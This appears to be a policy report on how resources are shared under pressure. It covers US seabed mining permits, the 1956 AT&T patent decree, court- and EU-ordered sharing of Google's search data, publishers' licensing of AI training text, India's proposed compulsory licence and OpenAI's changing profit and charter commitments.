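The company first applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres. In January 2026 it filed a combined application for exploration and mining that covered about 65,000 square kilometres. That area is roughly the size of Lithuania and holds an estimated 619 million tonnes of nodules. The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026) announced that the application had passed an early check by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which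 issues the permits. At the time, the company expected a permit by the end of March 2027.

By 9 November 2026 The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). This may not be the final decision, because NOAA must certify an application before it publishes a draft environmental study, takes public comments and decides on the permit. A NOAA official told an industry conference that the agency would issue its first certification for commercial mining within two months and its first permit within 12, according to amandavandyke's newsletter post *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. The two accounts are consistent if the December decision is about certification.

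Two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They say that NOAA certified an exploration application without letting the public see the studies behind it. The application appears to be the one NOAA certified in May for a separate area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Even if the groups win, the court may only require NOAA to repeat a step. Their claim is based on the procedures in the American law, so it does not test whether the United States may license the seabed at all.

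The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, argued in 2025 that the ban on mining outside the convention binds every country, including those that never joined. In July 2025 the Council asked its legal and technical commission to examine whether any contractors were breaching their obligations by taking part in schemes to mine outside the convention. The Authority can suspend or end a contract, but it has no means of stopping a ship.

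The company still has some ties to the Authority. In April 2026 it gave the Authority's public database data from ten years of biological and chemical sampling in the Pacific. Much of what it knows about the seabed comes from exploring under the Authority's contracts, so the regime helped it become a credible applicant elsewhere.

### What an outsider does to the members

An American permit gives a mining company an alternative to the Authority. Suppose mining under the Authority is worth 70 to a company after all charges. Under an American permit, the company would make 90 if buyers and other governments accept its right to the metals, but only 10 if they do not. With a 30% chance of rejection, the American permit is worth 66 (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10), so the company stays with the Authority. But it will leave if the Authority raises its charges by more than 4. If delay reduces the value of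 the Authority's contract to 50, the company will leave unless it thinks the chance of rejection is at least 50%.

The outsider thus limits what members can demand even of miners that stay. Members may respond by lowering their charges or by finishing the regulations faster, with weaker environmental rules. Companies that have followed the Authority's process also have less reason to continue if a rival gains by abandoning it. This pressure is growing. By October 2026, the areas claimed under American law rivalled in size those licensed by the Authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

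Members can push back against claims made outside the convention. It forbids them to recognize such claims, and they could also refuse to buy or process the metals. The United States is in a weaker position here than in 1984, because the seven countries that agreed to respect its licences then have all since joined the convention. But the members would have to act together, and some want the nickel and cobalt.

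A country that stayed outside an agreement on AI computing power would be harder to isolate than one that stayed outside the seabed mining rules. A seabed miner needs other countries to recognize its claim to a site that nobody owns. A company can run its own chips in its home country without that recognition, although it may still need foreign suppliers to add more.

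## Bell Labs patents and Google's search data: sharing under antitrust pressure

A company that faces an antitrust suit in its main market has to settle or fight, whereas a mining company that dislikes the seabed rules can look for another government to license it. In 1956 the American telephone company AT&T settled and licensed its existing patents free of charge so that it could keep its manufacturing arm. Google fought its suit, and in 2025 a federal court ordered it to share part of its search data with rivals, including AI companies. In October 2026 Google was still appealing, and a separate European law required it to start sharing similar data within months.

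### The price of keeping Western Electric

In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System provided most telephone service in the United States. It ran a research laboratory, Bell Labs, and bought most of its equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric. The Justice Department sued in 1949, arguing that this arrangement shut out other manufacturers, and asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

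The two sides settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement a court can enforce like any other judgment. AT&T kept Western Electric. In exchange, it licensed all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telephones, and promised to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications.

The threat of a break-up had made refusing a deal worse for AT&T, and it could end that threat by sharing its patents, which meant giving up little. Its promise to stay out of other businesses reduced the loss further. Once AT&T had agreed not to sell computers, it lost some royalties but no customers when a computer maker used its transistor patents. The threat was also probably weaker in 1956 than in 1949, because the Defense Department relied on Bell Labs and opposed a break-up. That may be why the terms were so lenient.

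### Who used the free patents

Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so later citations roughly measure how much new work a patent has led to. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) used this measure to test the decree's effect, comparing Bell's patents with exactly matched patents that Bell did not own.

The control group matters because citations change over time for many reasons. Suppose each group drew 100 citations a year before the decree, and afterwards the control group drew 90 and Bell's patents drew 105. Bell's patents would have gained only 5 citations a year, but they would be 15 ahead of similar patents, or about 17%. An earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), also titled *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, reported an increase of the same size. Young and small companies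 accounted for most of the increase.

The 2020 version found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. This is likely because the decree did not change where Bell bought its equipment. A manufacturer could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone exchange, but the Bell telephone companies were by far the largest customers and kept buying from Western Electric. The decree therefore did little for the equipment makers whose exclusion had prompted the suit. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

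Citations miss inventions that nobody patents. Bell Labs' work may also have been unusually promising in ways that matching cannot capture, but that would not easily explain why the gain appeared in other industries and not in Bell's own.

### How Google lost

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default on their devices, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

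The default deals brought Google more searches, and it used the clicks to improve its results, which attracted more users. One of its ranking systems trains on 13 months of user data, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need over 17 years to collect as much, according to the ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google therefore collects data about 16 times as fast. If people search for similar things on both, Bing will get a question about once a month if Google gets it 16 times, so Bing will take much longer to learn which page answers it.

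The Justice Department and the states wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused both requests but ruled that Google must share data, and he entered the final judgment on 5 December. Google had proposed only limits on its contracts and, unlike AT&T, never agreed to share anything to avoid a breakup.

### What rivals can get

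The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia covers two kinds of data. The first comes from Google's index, its catalogue of web pages. For each page, Google must supply the address, the dates when it first saw and last visited the page, a spam score, and notes on duplicates and device type. The list omits the pages' text, so a rival still has to fetch the pages itself.

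The second kind is user data, the records behind two systems called Glue and RankEmbed. Glue's records are largely raw data linking searches and results to what people did next, such as clicking on or hovering over a link. Google must supply the user data at least twice, and the court will decide how often after that. Business Standard calls the remedy a one-time snapshot, which may be true of the index data but not of the user data.

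Google can charge each rival only the extra cost of supplying it with the data (the marginal cost), and nothing towards the cost of collecting the data.

Rivals can also show their users Google's own search results, an arrangement called syndication, for up to 40% of their American searches in the first year. The limit then falls over five years, at a pace the court will set, because Mehta wants rivals to become independent. Google must charge them no more than it charges any other customer, and must supply search advertisements on similar terms.

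### AI companies qualify too

To receive any of this, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. It must also show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or with the companies in those markets. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which explains the judgment, names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble renewing their status each year.

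Google objected that AI products were outside the markets it had monopolized. Mehta replied that chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines, and that Google could repeat in AI what it had done in search if AI products were left out. But he narrowed the definition to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, which excludes an AI photo editor, for instance.

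The judgment lasts six years, but a five-year syndication licence can continue after it ends. Google wanted every licence to end with the judgment. Under that rule, a company that qualified in the fifth year would have had a licence for about a year, and Google would have had a reason to drag out negotiations.

A five-person technical committee helps the Justice Department and the states supervise all this. The Justice Department, one group of states and Google each choose a member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays the committee's costs. Members can interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and read its source code, but Google can ask the court to review any of the committee's recommendations. The parties promised Mehta they would bring him only the most important disputes, but he wrote that he was sceptical.

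### Privacy, free-riding and reverse engineering

Google (2025) argued that letting rivals resell or pass on the data would violate users' privacy. Mehta largely agreed, and wrote that the data would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after privacy safeguards were applied. His order requires the Justice Department and the states to consult the committee and choose those safeguards before Google shares any user data. Recipients may not sell or share the data unless the committee or the court allows it. He allowed for exceptions so that a search company could, for example, work with an AI company on a joint product.

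Google also warned about free-riding, in which a company might qualify, abandon its plans and put its own name on Google's results. The government's lawyers thought audits would deal with this, but Mehta sided with Google because an audit happens after the damage. Companies must therefore qualify again every year, and they cannot pass Google's search results on to other search companies. The falling limit on syndication is also meant to prevent free-riding.

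A broader version of the free-riding objection is that rivals should not benefit from data that Google earned by being better. Mehta answered that Google owed much of its scale to illegal contracts. He rejected its complaint about the price of syndication for similar reasons, because he thought the revenue it expected to lose came partly from the same contracts. Google's lawyers reply that people use its search engine because they prefer it. Some surely do, so the order probably gives rivals some data that Google would have collected without the contracts.

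Google said sharing its data would expose trade secrets that it could not recover if it won on appeal, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*. The judgment protects the most obvious secrets by excluding algorithms, ranking signals and trained language models. Google can also restrict automated copying of the results it syndicates, and Judge Mehta agreed that rivals should not use those results to train language models. However, a large enough record of searches and clicks may still allow some reverse engineering, in which rivals study what Google's system produces to work out how it ranks pages.

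### Waiting for the appeals court

In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing and syndication requirements during its appeal, but not the one-year limit on its default contracts. If Google wins, it can sign longer contracts again, but its rivals will keep whatever they have learned from its data.

On 7 May 2026, Mehta refused Google's request for a stay for the time being. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), he wrote that Google faced no immediate harm because sharing was "still months away". The government must warn him 45 days before any sharing starts, and Google can then ask again. The government's lawyers thought sharing might begin in the autumn or winter, an estimate Mehta called "rosy". He had planned to appoint the whole technical committee within 60 days of the judgment, but five months later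 it still lacked two members.

Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and the states want to keep the finding against Google but overturn the decision that lets it continue paying for default placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding, which would remove the basis for the sharing order. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. In early October they were still filing written arguments.

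### Europe's version

The European Union could require Google to share search data without proving that the company had broken the law. The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on gatekeepers, which are very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Google is the only gatekeeper for search engines, according to the legal commentary *Rolling with the Punches* (2026). Article 6(11) of the Act requires it to share anonymised data on rankings, searches, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

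That duty has applied since March 2024. In its first attempt to comply, Google removed between 90% and 100% of the distinct searches from the data and excluded AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Hardly any rivals took up the offer.

A filter can remove most of the distinct searches and still keep many of the total searches. Suppose ten people search, six for "weather" and the other four for something different each. A filter that drops anything only one person typed keeps 60% of the searches but loses four of the five distinct ones, or 80%. A small search engine needs the rare searches most, because it already gets plenty of common ones like "weather".

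After two years of talks, the Commission opened specification proceedings in January 2026. In these proceedings, it sets out exactly how a gatekeeper must comply but cannot impose a fine. A separate case for breaking the law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission consulted on draft measures in April and made its final decision on 16 July.

Under the decision, Google must remove names, account details and exact times, and drop searches that are very long or contain rare terms such as street addresses. Each remaining record must match at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data and must not try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks each recipient before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year.

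AI chatbots qualify if they offer web search. A company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of service there or more than €50 million in investment. It can use the data to improve its search service but not to train general-purpose AI models. This is a serious restriction for AI companies, which may want to improve their models as well as their search tools.

Google can recover the extra costs of sharing and earn a limited return on the capital sharing requires. Recipients split the recurring common costs equally. If those costs were €6 million a year, three recipients would pay €2 million each, and six would pay €1 million each. A small search engine might therefore struggle to afford the data if few others signed up.

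| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Court finding of illegal monopoly | Google's status as a gatekeeper |
| Data | Index details, searches and user behaviour | Rankings, searches, clicks and views |
| Google's live results | Yes, for a falling share of searches | No |
| Price of data | Marginal cost | Extra cost plus a limited return |
| Use by AI companies | To build or improve products that answer questions | To improve web search, but not to train general-purpose models |
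| Duration | Six years | While Google is a gatekeeper, but at most five years per recipient |
| Start | No firm date | January 2027 |

The Law Society Gazette's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026) gives the January start date and notes that the courts can still review the decision. The Commission will also review the measures every two years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argues that the measures could serve as a model for other jurisdictions. They may, but as of October 2026 nobody had tested whether rivals could do much with the data.

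### When the holder runs the system

AT&T could not degrade the patents it licensed, because the patent office had already published them. A manufacturer could read one and start work, and AT&T only had to refrain from suing. Google, however, has to prepare the search data it shares. It removes the personal details, builds the files and runs the connection that delivers live results. At each step it could comply with the order and still leave rivals with something slow or incomplete. This could happen even if Google acts in good faith, since a strict privacy filter protects users while also protecting Google from competition.

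Regulators can limit this by comparing what rivals get with what Google itself uses. Under the European decision, for example, Google should deliver the data as quickly as it receives them internally, as far as is technically feasible, but no sooner than seven days after a search. Google could not slow down the internal supply without hurting its own search engine. The American judgment has a weaker test for live results, which must be as fast and reliable as those Google supplies to its other syndication customers. Google could meet that standard by giving all of them equally poor service, although the judgment also uses the service they received in December 2025 as a baseline.

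Comparing outsiders' data with Google's doesn't work for privacy, because outsiders are supposed to get less. Somebody has to decide how much less, and Google knows the data best. In Europe this question took up much of the first two years. The American technical committee can read Google's source code, which should help it judge whether a proposed filter removes too much. But its five members have to check the work of one of the world's largest software companies.

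Delay is harder to prevent. If American sharing began in January 2027, about one year of the six-year judgment would already have passed, and search data lose value as the web changes. The five-year syndication licences are better protected from delay because they run from the day a company signs.

Good data alone do not bring a rival any users. Google can still pay to be the default, though it must renew the contracts every year, and the companies it pays have little reason to choose a poorer rival. The states told the appeals court that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Equipment makers had a similar problem after 1956, when they could use Bell's patents but could not sell to Bell's telephone companies. But anyone can switch search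 engines in a few seconds, whereas a telephone customer in 1956 usually had no other company to choose.

A court that ordered an AI developer to sell rivals access to its best model would face much the same difficulties as with search data. The developer would run the model on its own machines, so it could offer an older version, slow the model down at busy times or limit how much each rival used. An order to publish the weights would need far less supervision, as with AT&T's patents, but an appeals court could not undo the publication.

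## Training data: publishers, platforms and collective licences

A court and the European Commission had to order Google to share its search data, but AI developers copied newspapers, books and forum posts from the web before most owners thought to object. Since 2023 the owners have blocked the programs that collect their text, sold licences, sued, and begun to pool their rights. Some large publishers have won deals worth tens of millions of dollars a year, while small ones have received very little. An Indian proposal to pay every owner through one central body has stalled.

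### How the open web began to close

Developers collect training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A website can use a file called robots.txt to request that certain crawlers stay out, but the file cannot block them. Search engines have long respected these requests, and most websites let them in because they send visitors.

AI crawlers send websites hardly any visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that, in mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

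In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets. They used archived copies to reconstruct each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of each dataset came from sites that completely barred at least one of the main organizations collecting AI data. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sources it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and among large news sites from 3% to nearly 45%.

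A site counted as restricted even if it barred only one organization, which was often OpenAI. Among the leading sources of one dataset, sites with 26% of the text barred OpenAI, while sites with 10% barred Google's AI crawler and sites with 4% barred Meta's.

Newer counts cover websites instead of text, so they don't continue the earlier series. By August or September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites barred OpenAI's main crawler, and only 4.0% barred Google's search crawler, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). News publishers block far more often. About 75% of those sampled in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had barred an OpenAI crawler at some point, while fewer than 10% of the top retailers barred AI crawlers, probably because shops want chatbots to know about their products.

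Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, which stops them even if they ignore robots.txt. Some crawlers get around this by hiding who they are. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had blocked its declared crawler. The Polish news report *Nieoficjalnie* says the American magazine publisher People Inc. now allows 38 approved bots and blocks tens of thousands of others every day.

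Blocking only protects what a publisher has yet to publish. Developers still have the text they collected earlier.

### Private licences

A publisher that can block crawlers can sell access to its content. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon have signed deals with individual publishers, but most of the terms are secret.

| Deal | Use | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and Meta | AI licence | Up to $50 million a year | Three years |
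| People Inc. and Meta | Unlimited access | Flat fee, amount secret | Several years |
| Reach and Google | Experimental AI news features | Secret | About two years |
| CNN and Google | Experimental AI features; training rights not disclosed | Secret | Several years |

*Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Digiday) reports both Meta deals and takes the News Corp figure from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had relied longer than its rivals on the argument that it could use published text for free. It made its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

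Secrecy makes the next deal harder to price. Piers North, who runs the British newspaper group Reach, told Digiday in *Reach CEO touts Google AI deal as a template* that neither side is entirely sure what the content is worth. A two-year licence lets both sides correct a bad guess. Owners of oil leases had the same trouble valuing their holdings, but they had to fix their shares permanently.

Publishers increasingly sell live access, which lets an AI system look up articles while it answers a question. This gives them more bargaining power than selling text for training. A developer that has trained on an archive has little reason to pay for it again, but a publisher selling live access can withhold new articles if the developer doesn't renew.

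Few small publishers get such offers. Serena Dederding, from a British licensing body, told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers.

### What the Anthropic authors received

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Before trial, Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and in August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The US District Court for the Northern District of California made the settlement final in July 2026 with its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

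Only 482,460 works met the conditions for the settlement's list, so the payment comes to about $3,100 per work before deductions. The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested and allowed about $21 million for expenses, which leaves about $2,855 per work. Owners had claimed 91% of the works by April 2026. If the rest stay unclaimed, the payment could rise to about $3,130 per claimed work. Authors and publishers share this money.

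Anthropic settled because of what it could have lost without a deal. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, or $72 billion for the whole list. Even a 2% chance of that outcome meant an expected loss of $1.4 billion. The authors would have got nothing if they had lost at trial.

The settlement pays for past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and authors can still sue over anything its models produce. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy a used paperback for a few dollars and train on it, so the settlement's $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of training data. Many authors got nothing because the settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines.

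Other lawsuits have had mixed results. Mondaq's *Managing Automation & Protection Of Royalty Entitlements* reports that Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio and that the two planned a platform trained on licensed songs. In October 2026, a judge dismissed Penske Media's suit over Google's AI search summaries, though Penske can file it again, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*. Publishers keep suing, and in November the running list in Tobitt (2026), *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, added a case by Canadian publishers against Anthropic. Some owners sue or threaten one developer while selling to another. For example, Reach signed with Google and sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter.

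### The radio boycott of 1941

American songwriters faced a similar problem a century ago. They could not visit every restaurant that played their songs, and restaurants could not negotiate with each of them. In 1914 a group of composers and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). It sold blanket licences to play any song in its catalogue for a single fee, and shared the money among its members.

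Radio made ASCAP powerful, because stations could hardly fill a day without its members' songs. When ASCAP demanded much higher fees for 1941, the broadcasters refused. They had already founded a rival pool, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI). From 1 January, the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's songs and played BMI's smaller catalogue and out-of-copyright tunes instead. By the end of October, ASCAP had settled with the main networks for much less than it had demanded.

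The Justice Department had sued ASCAP too. A consent decree that year required ASCAP to offer similar users the same terms and to let members license their songs directly. Since 1950, a federal court has set the fee when ASCAP and a user cannot agree on one.

The boycott shows that a pool can charge only as much as buyers would lose by doing without it. A pool of old text would have little bargaining power, because developers already have copies and can find plenty of substitutes. A pool of news publishers would have much more, because current news has no out-of-copyright substitute. But if it covered most of the news, it would probably attract the same antitrust attention as ASCAP.

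### Small publishers need a pool more than large ones do

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would pay $10 million a year for a national newspaper's text and $500 a year for the text of each of 10,000 local websites. If negotiating a contract costs each side $5,000, the newspaper can easily afford it, but a local website would spend ten times its yearly fee, so none could sell on its own. A pool could license the text of all 10,000 websites together for $5 million a year. If it kept a fifth for its costs, each website would get $400 a year.

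The newspaper has little reason to join. If it did, the pool would earn $15 million and distribute $12 million. If the pool paid by the amount of text and the newspaper supplied 20% of it, the newspaper would get $2.4 million, less than a quarter of what it could earn alone. Its refusal also hurts the others, because a developer that already has the best-known newspapers needs the pool less.

A pool can avoid some of this conflict by letting members keep their private deals, as ASCAP is required to do. The Copyright Clearance Center (2026), an American licensing body, presents its voluntary collective licence for AI training as an addition to direct licences. A large publisher could then negotiate directly with Meta and leave the pool to license its work to thousands of smaller businesses.

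A pool can also pay by use. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of a collective scheme that pays this way, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Payments depend on how much an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher. A popular newspaper would earn more this way than if it were paid by volume. However, one customer is a small market, and a voluntary pool cannot force the large developers to buy licences.

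### India's proposal for a compulsory licence

In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee on AI and copyright. Most technology companies it consulted wanted to train on published works for free, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. The committee's working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (DPIIT, 2025), rejected both and proposed compulsory access in return for payment.

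Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not refuse. The committee considered letting owners opt out but thought this would mainly help large companies. Small creators often don't know they can opt out, and they cannot check whether a developer respected their choice.

Payment would work as follows:

1. A government-appointed committee sets a royalty rate, which the courts can review.
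2. Each developer pays that percentage of its worldwide revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works.
3. A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), collects the money.
4. CRCAT passes it to one organization for each class of works, such as music or books.
5. Those organizations pay the owners, including non-members who have registered their works.

The rate-setting committee would include officials, legal, financial and technical experts, and representatives of CRCAT and the developers, according to Legal Service India. Developers would pay annually, and only once a system earned revenue. The duty to pay would also apply to systems trained before the law, as BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains, so collecting data early would not exempt established developers.

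If a developer earns $10 billion a year worldwide and the rate is 1%, it pays $100 million a year. If a fifth of that goes to books and owners have registered two million of them, owners receive $10 a year per book. From this developer alone, an author would need about 300 years to collect what the Anthropic settlement pays for one book, although many developers would be paying into the scheme.

India would base its charge on a developer's worldwide revenue, which could cause trouble between countries. If 20 countries each charged 1% this way, a developer would owe 20% of its revenue.

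### Who objected, and why the plan stalled

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted free use of lawfully accessed works, with a right for owners to opt out. Copyright owners' groups also objected. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American group, argued that compulsory licences severely devalue works and that the committee had overlooked a growing licensing market. SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* added that the plan ignored open licences. These let people reuse a work only if they share the result on the same terms, and a royalty does not replace that condition.

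The licensing market that the Copyright Alliance defends exists mostly for large publishers. A study for the European Parliament (2025) favoured compulsory licensing under most of its assumptions, because relying on licensing markets alone risks high negotiating costs and too little training data. It also found that users rather than AI companies would bear most of the royalties.

Comments on the Indian paper closed on 6 February 2026. The government has published no revised version, and the committee had not met since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Government panel to study AI-copyright hasn't met since June*. One committee member said "the fizz has gone out from the government's side". Three law professors wrote in July that they understood an amendment to the Copyright Act was at an advanced stage, but BananaIP's *Copyright Act Amendment* says nobody has confirmed this.

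A court ruling has strengthened the developers' position. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an injunction against OpenAI. According to Legal 500's *Can A Publisher Say No To AI?* (2026), the court held provisionally that storing articles to train a model counts as fair dealing, which needs no licence. The judge noted that ANI had not used tools such as robots.txt to block AI crawlers. ANI has appealed.

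If the ruling stands, developers will have little reason to accept any royalty on training in India. Copyright owners, who rejected the compulsory licence because they wanted the right to refuse, could then receive no royalties and still be unable to refuse.

### Do established developers gain from costly data?

A developer that already has its data may benefit if newcomers must pay for theirs. Suppose one company has annual revenue of $10 billion and a start-up has $50 million. Licences costing a fixed $100 million would equal 1% of the first company's revenue but twice the start-up's. Under a 1% royalty, the start-up would pay $500,000. An established company that wanted to keep rivals out should therefore prefer private deals with large fixed fees. The Indian plan would protect such a company much less, especially since the company would also have to pay for systems it had already trained.

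There is little evidence so far that large developers lobby to make training data expensive. In India, most technology companies asked for free access. Websites that block AI developers have not clearly protected the leaders either, since Longpre and colleagues found that websites restricted OpenAI most and less widely known developers least. Still, a company can argue in court that training should be free while its licensing deals raise the price for everyone else, and it gains something whichever way the courts decide.

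### Can anyone tell which works a model used?

ASCAP could find out which songs a radio station played by listening to its broadcasts. But a model's weights contain no list of the works it was trained on, so outsiders have to infer which works were used.

One way to check whether a model was trained on a book is to prompt it until it reproduces a passage. This works for text the model has memorized but misses most other training text, and a famous passage may have come from a website that quoted the book. Another method, called membership inference, measures how well the model predicts a text, since models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. But they also predict clichés and common phrases well. Duan and colleagues tested such methods in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings.

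Even a much better test would be unreliable if a developer had used only a small share of the works tested. Suppose a developer used 100 of 1,000 books, and a test correctly flags 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 80 books correctly and 90 wrongly, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Owners can also plant evidence in advance. Meeus and colleagues, in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), hid invented sentences in documents and trained a small model on those documents. They could not detect medium-length traps that appeared 100 times. With longer traps repeated 1,000 times, their test distinguished traps the model had seen from traps it had not about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers routinely delete repeated text before training, which would remove many such traps.

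Records are much better evidence. The authors' lawyers identified the pirated books through documents Anthropic had to hand over, and could match its downloads to a list of titles. An auditor with access to a developer's datasets could do the same for other works, but would have to trust that the developer had handed over everything. The Indian committee thought requiring developers to disclose all their training data would be too burdensome. CRCAT would therefore have to divide much of the money by broad category, without knowing how much each work had contributed.

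Live use is easier to count because each request leaves a record on the publisher's server. Reach says it counted well over 100 million successful scrapes in six months. But a publisher cannot always tell who sent a disguised crawler, or who later bought the text it collected.

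## AI companies' own promises to share profits, models and compute

Publishers can sue over text that AI companies copied, but outsiders have no similar claim to the companies' profits, models or computing power, so what they get depends mostly on what the companies offer. OpenAI made its most generous promises in 2018 and 2019, when it had little to lose, and had backed away from the main ones by 2026. That year, AI companies began offering shares worth tens of billions of dollars, though often on terms they could still change.

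### Stepping aside for a rival

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, published a charter in 2018. Concerned that developers racing to build AGI would cut corners on safety, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

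A developer that kept this promise would give up its chance of coming first and put its staff and chips to work for a competitor. OpenAI had little to lose in 2018, when it had no outside shareholders and almost nothing to sell. OpenAI could also decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead. Even an honest judgment would have been difficult, because a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have had a reason to exaggerate its progress.

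Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the clause out of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the company published in April 2026. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, a much weaker commitment than working for a competitor. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which is probably right in practice. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and Altman did not say that the principles replaced it. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but gave no reason for dropping the clause.

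### From a profit cap to a block of shares

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its non-profit's control, because it needed investors to pay for compute. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive everything beyond that. OpenAI later said that the cap reduced the temptation to chase unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous, and that it was also a way to share the benefits.

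Altman argued in May 2025 that OpenAI's profit cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. This is not very convincing, because if competition kept profits low, investors would never reach the cap and it would cost them nothing. They had a reason to want it removed only if they thought OpenAI might become enormously profitable, or if the complicated structure put off other buyers.

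OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The Fletcher School reports that OpenAI put the Foundation's endowment at about $130 billion. The company had no public share price that could confirm this estimate.

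Suppose that under the old rules, investors and employees could have received up to $1 trillion before the non-profit got anything. (This figure is invented, and the example leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares.)

| Total paid out over time | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | Nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
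| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The non-profit gains from the change if OpenAI is very successful, but it loses most if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case the cap was mainly meant to cover.

When OpenAI restructured, it also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

### How the Windfall Clause would work

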